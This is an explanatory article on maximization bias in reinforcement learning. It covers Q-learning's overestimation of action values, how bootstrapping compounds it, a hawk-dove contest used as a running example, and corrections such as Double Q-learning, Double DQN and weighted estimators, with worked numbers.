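# Maximization bias and overestimated action values in reinforcement learning agents

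## Action values, learning by trial and error, and a game of conflict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which choices bring it the most reward. Many such agents keep a running estimate of how much reward each choice will lead to, and mostly take the choice with the highest estimate. Because the estimates come from limited and noisy experience, some are too high and some too low, and an agent that picks the highest will tend to pick one that is too high. Researchers call this upward error maximization bias and have studied it at length in agents that learn alone. Much less work deals with two learners that want the same thing and can each fight for it or give way. The question in that setting is whether the way an agent learns its estimates can make it expect too much reward from fighting.

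### What the agent learns

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe the interaction between an agent and its environment using three signals. The state is the situation the agent is in, the action is what it does there, and the reward is a single number the environment returns. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

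The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power k − 1, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters.

The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes that action in a given state and then follows some policy. The value depends on that policy. In chess, for example, moving a queen into the middle of the board may be a good move only if the player can follow it up. An estimate is therefore too high or too low only relative to a policy. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) uses the word overestimation in this sense, to mean that the estimated action value is above the true value under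 the policy in question.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins introduced in 1989, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it got and s′ is the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is a new estimate of the value of taking action a in state s. The error is the target minus the old estimate, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

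Suppose an agent repeatedly meets the same rival over the same kind of prize, so that the next state is always another meeting. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.1, and let the agent's estimates be 12.5 for fighting and 11.8 for yielding. The agent fights, the rival fights too, and the reward is −3. The target is −3 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 8.25. That is 4.25 below the old estimate, so the estimate for fighting drops by a tenth of 4.25, to 12.075, which is still higher than the estimate for yielding. Only the −3 in the target came from experience, and the other 11.25 came from the agent's own earlier estimate of how well things would go from there.

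Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping, which Sutton and Barto describe as learning "a guess from a guess". Their example is a drive home. The driver leaves the office expecting a trip of 30 minutes, reaches the car in the rain and revises the total to 40, clears the highway quickly and revises it to 35, gets stuck behind a truck, and arrives after 43. A bootstrapping learner moves each prediction toward the next one, so it starts raising the 30-minute prediction as soon as the driver reaches the car. A learner that doesn't bootstrap waits until the driver gets home and then moves every prediction toward 43.

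Bootstrapping lets the agent learn in the middle of a long task, or in one that never ends. For a fixed policy, the simplest bootstrapping method provably converges to the correct values if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and in practice it tends to get there faster than waiting for complete outcomes. Most of modern reinforcement learning depends on bootstrapping. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, traces bootstrapped targets through deep Q-networks, which replace the table of Q-values with a neural network, and through several later families of methods. But bootstrapping also spreads errors. If the estimate for a later state is too high, the estimate for the state before it moves toward something too high as well.

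### Exploring, forgetting and reusing experience

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can keep choosing a worse one. Sutton and Barto tested this greedy agent on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions and noisy rewards. It earned a reward of about 1 per step, compared with a best possible of about 1.55, and found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first few tries of the best action had given low rewards, and it never tried it again.

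The common remedy is epsilon-greedy choice. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks at random among all of them. At ε = 0.1 the agents in that experiment usually found the best action sooner, though they could never choose it more than 91% of the time, because the random picks go on forever. (With only two actions, such an agent takes the one it rates lower 5% of the time.)

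The learning rate α determines how much weight past results get. If α shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and each target is simply the reward received, the estimate is the plain average of all rewards from that action. If α stays fixed, recent results weigh more. At α = 0.1, the latest reward gets a weight of 0.1 and a reward from ten tries earlier gets about 0.035. With a fixed α, the estimate never fully settles, because each new result changes it. Sutton and Barto nonetheless recommend a fixed α for problems in which the true values drift, because a plain average would weight old results as heavily as new ones.

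Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning it learns about one way of behaving while the agent follows another. Its update uses the max, so it values the next state as though the agent will take its top-rated action there, even if the agent's next move is random. An on-policy method learns the value of what the agent does, including its random moves. Sarsa, the best-known example, has the same update as Q-learning, except that it replaces the max with the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next.

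The difference shows up in a small grid world where each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off a cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both methods explored with ε = 0.1. Q-learning found the shortest route, right along the edge, and random moves occasionally took the agent over. Sarsa settled on a longer route away from the edge and earned more reward during training. Q-learning's values were right for an agent that had stopped making random moves, but the agent was still making them during training.

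Off-policy learning lets an agent keep learning from old experience. Deep Q-networks store recent steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so a single step can be used in many updates. They also compute their targets from a copy of the network that stays frozen for a while, because otherwise the targets would shift with every update. Nagarajan and colleagues use the same design in their agents.

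### Learning without a maximum

A different family of methods changes the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. In a policy gradient method, the agent plays, adds up its reward, and raises the probability of the actions that went with a good result. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, does this from complete episodes, and *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) treats it as the standard case of learning without a value function. Most versions subtract a baseline from the result, such as the average return from that state, so that actions become more likely if they beat the baseline and less likely if they fall short. The baseline often comes from a critic, a learned model that predicts future reward, and critics usually bootstrap, so they can be wrong too. But an ordinary policy gradient update never takes the highest of several estimated action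 values and treats it as the true value.

### The hawk-dove game

The simplest model of a fight over a prize is the hawk-dove game, which biologists developed to study contests between animals and which game theorists also know as Chicken. Two players want the same resource, and each plays hawk (fight) or dove (yield). Huang and Wu (2022), in *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies*, give the usual version, with a prize worth V and a fight that costs C, where C is larger than V. Two hawks split the prize minus the cost, two doves split the prize, and a hawk that meets a dove takes everything. With V = 4 and C = 10 the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

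| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| **Dove** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Hawk is aggressive in the sense that it earns a high reward if the other side yields and harms both sides otherwise. It is risky, but not necessarily a mistake. Against a rival who always yields, hawk earns 4 and dove earns 2, so a perfectly accurate learner would play hawk every time.

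The value of each action depends on the probability p that the rival fights. On average, hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p, and dove earns 2 − 2p. If the rival fights a fifth of the time, hawk is worth 2.6 and dove 1.6. If the rival fights three fifths of the time, hawk is worth −0.2 and dove 0.8.

Learning beside other learners is harder than learning alone because the other learners' behavior changes. The proof that Q-learning finds the right values assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same chances of each outcome. A rival that is also learning breaks that assumption. If it has just lost a few damaging fights, it may start to yield more often, so p falls and hawk becomes a better action than before, even though the first agent has not changed. Hawk's value also moves three and a half times as fast as dove's when p changes, so the agent's estimate of it goes out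 of date sooner.

Suppose half the experience in an agent's replay buffer dates from a time when the rival fought with probability 0.2, and half from now, when it fights with probability 0.6. In the pooled data, hawk averages (2.6 − 0.2)/2 = 1.2 and dove averages (1.6 + 0.8)/2 = 1.2. The agent would rate the two equally, although hawk is now a full point worse. Its estimate is 1.4 too high for hawk and 0.4 too high for dove. These errors come entirely from old data, not from taking a maximum. If the rival had instead become less aggressive, the old data would make the agent undervalue fighting.

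The two actions are equally good when 4 − 7p = 2 − 2p, which gives p = 0.4, or V/C, and both then earn 1.2. If both players fight with probability 0.4, neither can gain by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is called a mixed equilibrium because the players randomize. Both players fight in 16% of meetings, and each such fight loses them a total of 10, an average of 1.6 per meeting. Together they therefore earn 2.4 per meeting, compared with the 4 they would share if both always yielded. Over endless meetings with γ = 0.9, earning 1.2 per meeting is worth 12, so the agent in the earlier example, which valued fighting at 12.5, overestimated it by 0.5 if its rival was playing the equilibrium.

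An epsilon-greedy learner can't play this equilibrium at any given moment. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it fights with probability 5% or 95%, depending on which action has the higher estimated value. It can reach 40% only as an average over a period in which the ranking of the two actions switches repeatedly.

The game has two more equilibria, in each of which one player always fights and the other always yields. Agents that can recognize each other may well settle into one of these. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 groups of six agents on Chicken, with payoffs of 5 for fighting a player who yields, −2 for yielding to a fighter, −10 each when both fight and 0 each when both yield. Each agent observed only its opponent's identity. The researchers measured an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds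 in which it fought. The agents formed dominance hierarchies, in which an agent nearly always fights some opponents and nearly always yields to others. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies. The researchers also removed the agents' ability to tell opponents apart and found that the hierarchies depended on it.

In the mixed equilibrium of their game, each side fights with probability 5/13, or about 0.38, which is close to the 0.4 here. Their experiment shows that trained agents can settle into stable patterns of fighting and yielding. It doesn't test whether overestimated action values push agents toward fighting, because their agents learned by PPO, a policy gradient method.

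At the mixed equilibrium, hawk and dove have the same average payoff, but hawk's payoffs vary much more. Hawk yields −3 with probability 0.4 and 4 with probability 0.6. These payoffs differ by 7, so their standard deviation is 7 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 3.4. Dove yields 0 or 2 with the same probabilities, for a standard deviation of about 1.0. If an agent tries each action ten times and averages the results, its estimates will typically be off by about 1.1 for hawk and about 0.3 for dove. It would need roughly twelve times as many tries of hawk as of dove to estimate both values equally precisely.

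## What maximization bias is and how it grows

At the mixed equilibrium, hawk and dove are each worth 1.2. An agent that tries each action ten times will estimate both values somewhat wrongly, but over many such agents the errors in each estimate cancel out. If the errors are roughly normal, however, the higher of the two estimates averages about 1.65. The agent averaged its payoffs correctly, so the excess of 0.45 comes entirely from picking the higher estimate.

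### Definition and proof

Suppose an agent has m actions and an estimate X for each of them, and suppose each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the same learning process equals the action's true value. The maximization bias is the average of the highest estimate minus the highest true value, and it is never negative:

E[max X] ≥ max E[X]

The result follows from Jensen's inequality, E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]) for any convex function f. The maximum is convex because the largest entry in the average of two lists can't exceed the average of their largest entries. For example, (0, 2) and (2, 0) both have a maximum of 2, but their average, (1, 1), has a maximum of 1. Taking f to be the maximum gives E[max(X)] ≥ max(E[X]), where X is the list of estimated action values.

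The bias can also be shown without convexity. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best action, so the average of the highest estimate is at least that action's true value. The bias is above zero whenever there is some chance that another action gets a higher estimate than the best one.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a main reason Q-learning often failed when researchers combined it with neural networks and similar methods. Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006), *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three projects are all worth 0 and an analyst's estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the project chosen on that basis falls short of its estimate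 by 0.85 on average.

The bias is larger when the true values are closer together. With two options and the same normal errors, it is 0.56 if the options are equally good, 0.20 if one is better by 1, and about 0.01 if one is better by 3, because the better option then nearly always has the higher estimate. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper replaced some of the simulated figures but kept the finding that expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart.

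### How large the error is

Thrun and Schwartz worked out the size for one simple kind of error. If the errors in the next state's m action values are random and uniform between −e and e, the Q-learning target is too high on average by up to

γ e (m − 1)/(m + 1)

If m points fall at random between −e and e, they divide the interval into m + 1 gaps with an average length of 2e/(m + 1). The highest point lies, on average, one gap below e, at e − 2e/(m + 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1). The target multiplies the next state's value by the discount factor γ, so the average excess is γe(m − 1)/(m + 1). It is this large when all the actions are equally good and smaller otherwise.

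With e = 1, the fraction is 1/3 for two actions and 9/11, or about 0.82, for ten. At γ = 0.95, the target is then too high by about 0.32 for two actions and 0.78 for ten.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) proved a lower bound on the overestimation. They assume that all m actions in a state have the same true value, and that the estimation errors sum to zero across the actions, with a mean squared error of C > 0. Then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The errors need not follow a particular distribution, be independent, or even be random. At least one must be positive, because they sum to zero and are not all zero.

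With two actions, the errors can only be +√C and −√C, so the excess is exactly √C, or 1 if C = 1. With ten actions and C = 1, the bound is 1/3, and the excess equals this bound when nine estimates are 1/3 too high and the tenth is 3 too low.

This bound falls as the number of actions grows, while the value given by Thrun and Schwartz's formula rises. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the fall to the bound describing the most favorable case, which requires a very specific pattern of errors. The excess typically increases with the number of actions. For independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.56 for two actions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.4 for eighty.

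The bias also has a general upper bound, which Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, give as the square root of (m − 1)/m times the sum of the variances of the estimates. For ten tries each of hawk and dove, the bound is about 0.80, compared with the bias of 0.45 above. Waltz and Okhrin also note that the bias is particularly large when the true values are nearly equal, a condition that a mixed equilibrium meets by definition.

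### How bootstrapping compounds it

Bootstrapping passes an excess of 0.78 in one target back to the previous state, where Q-learning takes another maximum over noisy estimates and adds a new excess to the old one.

Suppose every state has ten equally good actions, γ is 0.95, and fresh errors between −1 and 1 recur at every backup (an update of one state's estimate from the next state's). If the next state's values are already too high by x, the new target is too high by 0.78 + 0.95x. Starting from x = 0, the excess goes to 0.78, then 1.52, then 2.22, and after ten backups it is about 6.2. It stops growing when x = 0.78 + 0.95x, which gives

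x = γ e (m − 1)/(m + 1) ÷ (1 − γ) = 0.777/0.05 ≈ 15.5

So errors that never exceed 1 lead to a steady excess of about 15.5. The excess would be about 6.3 with two actions, as in the hawk-dove game, and 81 with ten actions and γ = 0.99.

This example is a simplification. Real states rarely have ten equally good actions, and the errors shrink with experience for a single agent that keeps its estimates in a table and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. But a neural network's errors may not shrink with more data, and a rival that keeps changing its behavior keeps causing new ones.

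*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) includes a simulation that comes close to the constant-error case. The simulation added zero-mean normal noise to the next state's values whenever it computed a target, and Q-learning settled on values above the optimal ones. It also ran Sarsa-style updates, which average over the policy's actions instead of taking a maximum. Zero-mean noise cancels out in such an average, as long as the policy doesn't favor the actions whose noise is positive.

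### Roulette

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) contains the best-known demonstration. An agent at a roulette table can place any of 170 different one-dollar bets or walk away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average and leads back to the same table, while walking away pays 0 and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.95. The best policy is to leave at once, so the correct value of a typical bet is about −$0.05.

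Van Hasselt updated the estimates for all 171 actions in every trial and averaged the results over ten runs. After 100,000 trials with a linear learning rate of 1/n, Q-learning valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. With a rate of 1/n^0.8, which gives recent results more weight, the values were between $9.58 and $9.64.

The error was still so large after 100,000 trials partly because the learning rate of 1/n gives the noisy early targets as much weight as the latest ones. If all the bets are overestimated by the same amount and no further noise comes in, update n multiplies the overestimate by 1 − 0.05/n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 trials then removes only about a fifth of it, and halving it takes about a million times as many trials. The proof that Q-learning converges still holds here, but convergence this slow makes it of little practical use.

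The errors were almost identical across the bets, with a spread of 4 cents. This is because every bet leads to the same table and so shares the same inflated estimate of what comes next. For choosing between bets, the error is harmless. But walking away has no next state, so its value stays at 0 and the agent compares $22.65 with 0 when it should compare −$0.05 with 0. An agent that acted on these values would keep betting. (That last step is an inference, since van Hasselt measured the values and did not let an agent choose its bets from them.)

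The repeated hawk-dove game has a similar structure. If fighting and yielding both lead to another meeting in the same state, both action values include the same inflated estimate of the future, so the inflation alone doesn't make the agent prefer fighting. It can change the agent's behavior if fighting and yielding lead to different states, or if the agent can leave the contest, as it can in roulette. When leaving is possible, bootstrapped overestimation could keep the agent in a contest it ought to leave.

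### Noise, poor approximation and uniform inflation

The average of many noisy rewards from one action is an unbiased estimate of that action's expected reward. Noise causes an upward bias only when the agent takes the maximum over several such averages. Van Hasselt points out that the same bias arises when the rewards are fixed but the next state is random.

Poor function approximation can also contribute to the bias, even when there is no randomness. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this with ten actions that all had the same true value in any given state. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at a handful of states, leaving out a different pair of neighboring states each time. The ten curves disagreed, and the maximum of the ten was above the true value almost everywhere. When they used a more flexible polynomial that could match all of its data points exactly,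 the estimates were further off in the omitted states and the overestimation got worse. A bigger network therefore does not necessarily reduce the bias.

Outdated experience, as in the replay-buffer example of the last section, can also add to the bias, because Q-learning takes its maximum over the outdated estimates and uses the result to update its estimates for other states. Van Hasselt and colleagues list a changing environment among the sources of error that can push estimates upward in this way.

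If every action in every state is overvalued by the same amount, the agent makes the same choices as it would with correct values. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADDQ* that only local differences in overestimation can mislead an agent. In their small example, the agent goes left or right and then picks one of several actions with normally distributed rewards. Suppose each side has ten actions. Those on the left earn 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and those on the right lose 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 10. After 100 tries of each action, at γ = 0.95, an agent that takes the maximum of its estimates will on average value going left at about 0.3 and going right at about 1.0. Both values are too high, but the right-hand one is inflated far more, so the agent will usually go the wrong way.

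### Overestimation in Atari games

Until the mid-2010s, it was unclear how much maximization bias mattered for large neural networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested for it in deep Q-networks (DQN) learning to play 49 Atari 2600 games from the screen image. This setting was in some ways favorable to Q-learning, because the games are deterministic and the network is flexible.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" measured this bias in DQN on 49 Atari games. The researchers trained a network on each game for 200 million frames, which took about a week, and regularly recorded its average estimate of future discounted reward. Then they ran the trained agents and added up the discounted reward the agents received. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so much that the researchers had to plot them on a logarithmic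 scale, and the agents' scores dropped when the growth began.

The timing alone would not prove that the overestimation caused the drop. Stronger evidence came from changing only the target, so that one network picks the next action and an older copy of it supplies the value, a version of the double estimator. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's, and the score in Asterix rose from 70% to 180%. But the score in Centipede fell from 63% to 21%, and in Pong the original network already played optimally despite a slight overestimate. Overestimation occurred in all of these games and was often harmful, but it did not always lead to a bad policy.

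Nagarajan and colleagues later repeated the measurement on 57 games, using agents that already had the corrected target. These agents still overestimated action values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers attributed this to the older copy of the network being too similar to the current one, so that the two tend to make the same errors.

### What determines the size

More experience reduces the overestimate only slowly. Döring and colleagues proved a lower bound for their left-or-right problem, in which an agent tries each of k actions N times and the rewards have standard deviation σ. At γ = 0.95, the estimated value of going to the side with those actions is too high on average by at least about 0.64 σ√(ln k)/√N. With ten actions, a standard deviation of 10 and 100 tries of each action, the bound is about 0.98. Halving it takes 400 tries of each action.

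The discount factor has a much larger effect, as the division by 1 − γ in the steady-state formula suggests. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured it in CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole and gets a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. At γ = 0.999, the best possible value of the starting state is about 181, and a deep Q-network overestimated it by 1,459. At γ = 0.97, the best possible value is about 34, and the network overestimated it by only 3.5 and balanced the pole just as well. But lowering γ also changes the agent's objective, and the researchers warn that a low γ may keep the agent from learning the best policy.

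They also tried Q-learning on a small grid where every step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 at random. With a decaying learning rate, the estimate for the starting state was 14.4 too high. A fixed learning rate of 0.05 cut the error to about 0.1, probably because the noisy early targets then had less influence on the estimates over time. In blackjack, where a hand takes only a few decisions and errors have little chance to compound, ordinary Q-learning's estimate was only 0.008 too high. The researchers describe their results as preliminary, and they tuned the settings to each task.

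In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent between 20 and 80 actions, each with a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates at γ = 0.95, the highest estimate was above 0 in every case and rose with the number of actions. This effect is weak in the plain hawk-dove game, which has only two actions, but it could matter more in contests with many possible moves.

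Neural networks may add overestimation even without noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a feedback loop that starts when an action earns a positive reward and the network represents the next state much like the first. Raising the action's value in the first state then raises it in the next state too. That action becomes more likely to have the highest value there, which raises the target again. If the agent replays one such step repeatedly, the estimate climbs toward r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor.

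For a meeting in which the agent fights and the rival yields, r is 4, and with γ = 0.9 the limit is 40, whereas the game is worth 12 at the mixed equilibrium. This case is extreme because a real replay buffer would also contain fights in which the agent loses 3. Chen and colleagues studied the Atari game Alien rather than contests, and counted how often the highest-valued next action was the same as the action just taken. In a batch of 32 steps with 18 possible actions, chance would give about two matches, and they found persistently more. But repeating an action is often right in a game where little changes from one moment to the next, so the count is consistent with the feedback loop but doesn't show how much of the overestimation the loop causes.

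## Double estimators: choosing with one estimate and judging with another

Maximization bias arises because an agent uses the same payoffs to choose the best-looking action and to value it, so any luck in them counts twice. The double estimator removes this double counting by randomly dividing the agent's experience into two sets, A and B, and estimating every action's value separately from each. The agent uses A to pick the best-looking action and B to value that action. If hawk ranks highest in A because of a few lucky wins, those wins don't affect its estimate from B.

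### The lemma and a small example

Call the action with the highest estimate in A a*. Because B is independent of A, the luck that made a* look good in A has no influence on B's estimate of it. On average, then, B's estimate of a* equals the true value of a*. Averaging over all the ways the data in A could have turned out gives

E[B's estimate of a*] = Σ P(a* = j) × (true value of action j) ≤ highest true value

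The middle expression is a weighted average of the true values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Van Hasselt proved this as a lemma and showed that the double estimator falls short of the true maximum on average exactly when there is some chance that A picks an action that is not truly the best. If all the actions are equally good, the double estimator is unbiased. At the mixed equilibrium it therefore averages exactly 1.2, the true value of both hawk and dove.

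Now suppose the rival fights half the time. Hawk is worth 4 − 7 × 0.5 = 0.5 and dove is worth 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The agent tries each action twice and puts one try of each into A and the other into B. In A, hawk earned either 4 or −3 and dove earned either 2 or 0, so hawk looks better exactly when the rival yielded on its one try, which happens half the time. B's estimate averages 0.5 when the agent picks hawk and 1 when it picks dove. The double estimator therefore averages 0.75, which is 0.25 below the true maximum of 1. A's own estimate of the action it picks averages 2.5, because it is always 4 for hawk and averages 1 for dove.

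More data helps only slowly. With ten tries of each action, split five and five, the agent still picks hawk 39% of the time and the double estimate averages 0.80. Pooling all ten tries and taking the maximum gives 1.25. In this case the double estimate is too low by about as much as the maximum is too high. The double estimator has a clear advantage only when the actions are nearly equal in value.

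An underestimate can distort choices just as an overestimate can. Suppose an agent could leave the contest for a guaranteed reward of 0.9. It should stay, because dove is worth 1, but it would leave if it estimated dove's value at 0.80.

### Double Q-learning, line by line

Double Q-learning applies this idea to the maximum in the Q-learning target. It keeps two tables of action values, QA and QB.

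1. Fill both tables with starting values and begin in some state s.
2. Choose an action a using both tables. Van Hasselt averaged the two values for each action and then chose epsilon-greedily.
3. Take the action and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
4. Pick one of the tables to update, for example by flipping a coin.
5. If the coin picks A, find the action a* with the highest value in QA(s′, ·), and update QA(s, a) ← QA(s, a) + α [ r + γ QB(s′, a*) − QA(s, a) ].
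6. If the coin picks B, do the same with the roles reversed: find the best action b* in QB(s′, ·) and take its value from QA.
7. Move to s′ and go back to step 2.

The agent from the first section repeatedly meets the same rival, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. If its table A holds 12.5 for fighting and 11.8 for yielding, and its table B holds 11.4 and 12.0, the averages are 11.95 and 11.9, so the agent fights. The rival fights too, and the agent's reward is −3. If the coin picks A, the best next action in A is fighting, which B values at 11.4. The target is −3 + 0.9 × 11.4 = 7.26, so A's estimate for fighting drops from 12.5 to about 11.98, and table B doesn't change. Q-learning with table A alone would have used 12.5 in the target, and the estimate would have dropped only to 12.075.

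Each experience updates only one table, which keeps the two sets of data separate. Van Hasselt argued that this does not make the method less data-efficient, since the agent can still use both tables to choose its actions, but later researchers have disputed his claim.

He also proved that both tables converge to the optimal values under conditions close to those for Q-learning: a finite problem with fixed outcome probabilities, lookup tables, suitably shrinking learning rates, and every action tried infinitely often in every state. He rewrote the update as an ordinary Q-learning update plus γ times the gap between the two tables' values for a*. Because this gap shrinks to zero, the usual convergence argument applies.

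In roulette, where Q-learning valued losing bets at over $20, double Q-learning got close to the right values much faster and showed no significant underestimation. The second test was a three-by-three grid with the random rewards of −12 or +10 described in the last section. Double Q-learning earned much more per step there than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was not much closer than Q-learning's to the correct 0.36. An agent's behavior is therefore a poor guide to how accurate its estimates are.

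### Double DQN

Ordinary DQN uses its frozen copy, the target network, both to pick the next action and to value it. Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in the study of Atari games described earlier, changes one part of the target:

r + γ Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

Here θ are the weights of the online network, which is being trained, θ⁻ are the weights of the target network, and argmax gives the action with the highest value. The online network picks the action and the target network estimates its value. The method needs no extra network and adds almost no computation.

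But the two networks are only partly independent, because they have learned from much of the same experience. Right after each copy they are identical, so Double DQN behaves like Q-learning until further training makes them differ.

Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore also tried a tuned version that copied the network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000. On 49 games, started from positions that a human expert had reached, the median score was 47.5% of the human level for DQN, 88.4% for Double DQN and 116.7% for the tuned version. The tuned version also explored less and had a slightly different output layer, so the longer interval accounts for only part of its gain over Double DQN.

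### Deep Double Q-learning

For some years, the deep version of double Q-learning, Double DQN, trained only one set of values. Nagarajan and colleagues built an agent, Deep Double Q-learning, that trains two. They identify three features of the original algorithm, of which Double DQN has only the first: it picks the next action with one estimate and values it with another; it trains both estimates, building each one's targets from the other; and it trains each on its own data.

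Their standard agent is a single network with two output layers, one for each set of values. It also keeps frozen copies of both. At each update it draws two different random batches from one replay buffer and trains one set of values on each. It updates every eight steps instead of every four, because each update trains both sets.

They trained it on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and outperformed it in 47. They also tried versions whose two sets of values share less of the network. The table gives the average of the middle half of human-normalized scores, relative to Double DQN.

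| Version | What the two sets of values share | Score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All layers but the last | +31% | Usually lower than Double DQN's |
| Partly separate | Image-processing layers | +32% | Lower still, often below zero |
| Fully separate | Replay buffer only | +23% | Lowest, often below zero |

Overestimation fell steadily as the two sets of values became more independent, which supports the explanation that shared errors cause the remaining overestimation in Double DQN. The scores did not follow the same pattern. On 11 of the games, the researchers also gave each set of values its own replay buffer, half the usual size. Overestimation dropped again, but the standard version scored slightly worse and the fully separate one much worse.

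The researchers checked whether the slower update schedule alone could explain the results. With twice as many updates, the new agent still overestimated less than Double DQN, though its scores fell. Giving Double DQN the slower schedule didn't improve its scores. The two estimates thus seem to reduce overestimation for the reason the theory gives, but an agent with more accurate values didn't always play better. The researchers add that overestimation can help or hurt, depending on the game.

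### Slower learning and its remedy

Keeping two tables doubles the memory. For deep networks the overhead is smaller if most layers are shared, and the standard Deep Double Q-learning agent ran 11% slower than Double DQN. The larger drawback is that each table learns from only half the experience. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, tested Double Q-learning on a version of the cliff grid from the first section, where the rewards are fixed and there is little noise to correct. It had no advantage over Q-learning there, and did much worse when exploration decreased over time.

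The obvious remedy is a higher learning rate. Weng, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning*, analyzed its effect on the mean-squared error, the average squared distance between the estimates and the correct values. Suppose Q-learning uses a learning rate of g/n at step n and double Q-learning uses 2g/n, for a large enough constant g. In the long run, each table of double Q-learning has an error at least as large as Q-learning's, but the average of the two tables has exactly the same error as Q-learning. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, Q-learning needed 645 episodes on average to find a good policy. Double Q-learning with the doubled rate needed 518, or 488 when its two tables were also averaged.

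The proof assumes that both methods converge and that there is a single best policy. Weng and colleagues analyze the late stage of learning, when the agent has settled on that policy and the maximum always picks the same action, so their result concerns the noise left over after the maximization bias has gone. The assumption of a single best policy fails at a mixed equilibrium, where hawk and dove are equally good. Their simulations on grids with several best policies still agreed with the theory.

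### Estimators between the two extremes

On average, the single estimator is too high and the double estimator never is, so a mixture of the two could be about right. *Weighted Double Q-Learning* (Zhang, Pan and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses a weighted average of both as the target. In the example with one try per set, A's own estimate averaged 2.5, B's averaged 0.75 and the true value was 1, so a weight of one seventh on A's estimate would make the mixture right on average. If the rival fought 40% of the time instead, the double estimator would be unbiased and the right weight would be zero. The right weight depends on the true values, which the agent doesn't know.

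*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) notes that double Q-learning works well when all the action values are very similar, but that either it or ordinary Q-learning can hurt on other problems, and a designer often can't tell in advance which to prefer. Another option is to average the estimates of all the actions, weighting each by the probability that its action is the best, rather than picking one action. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead adjusts its weighting parameter using returns from the agent's most recent play, which provide a check from outside the estimates.

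Zhu and Rigotti's self-correcting Q-learning needs only one table. It compares the current estimates with those from one update earlier and picks the next action by the highest value of

Q_now − β (Q_now − Q_before)

where β is a constant of at least 1. It then takes the value of that action from the current table. The correction counts against actions whose estimates have just risen. Suppose a win has raised the estimate for fighting from 12.2 to 12.5, while yielding stays at 11.8. With β = 2, fighting scores 12.5 − 0.6 = 11.9, so the method still picks it and uses 12.5 in the target. With β = 4, it scores 11.3, so the method picks yielding and uses 11.8.

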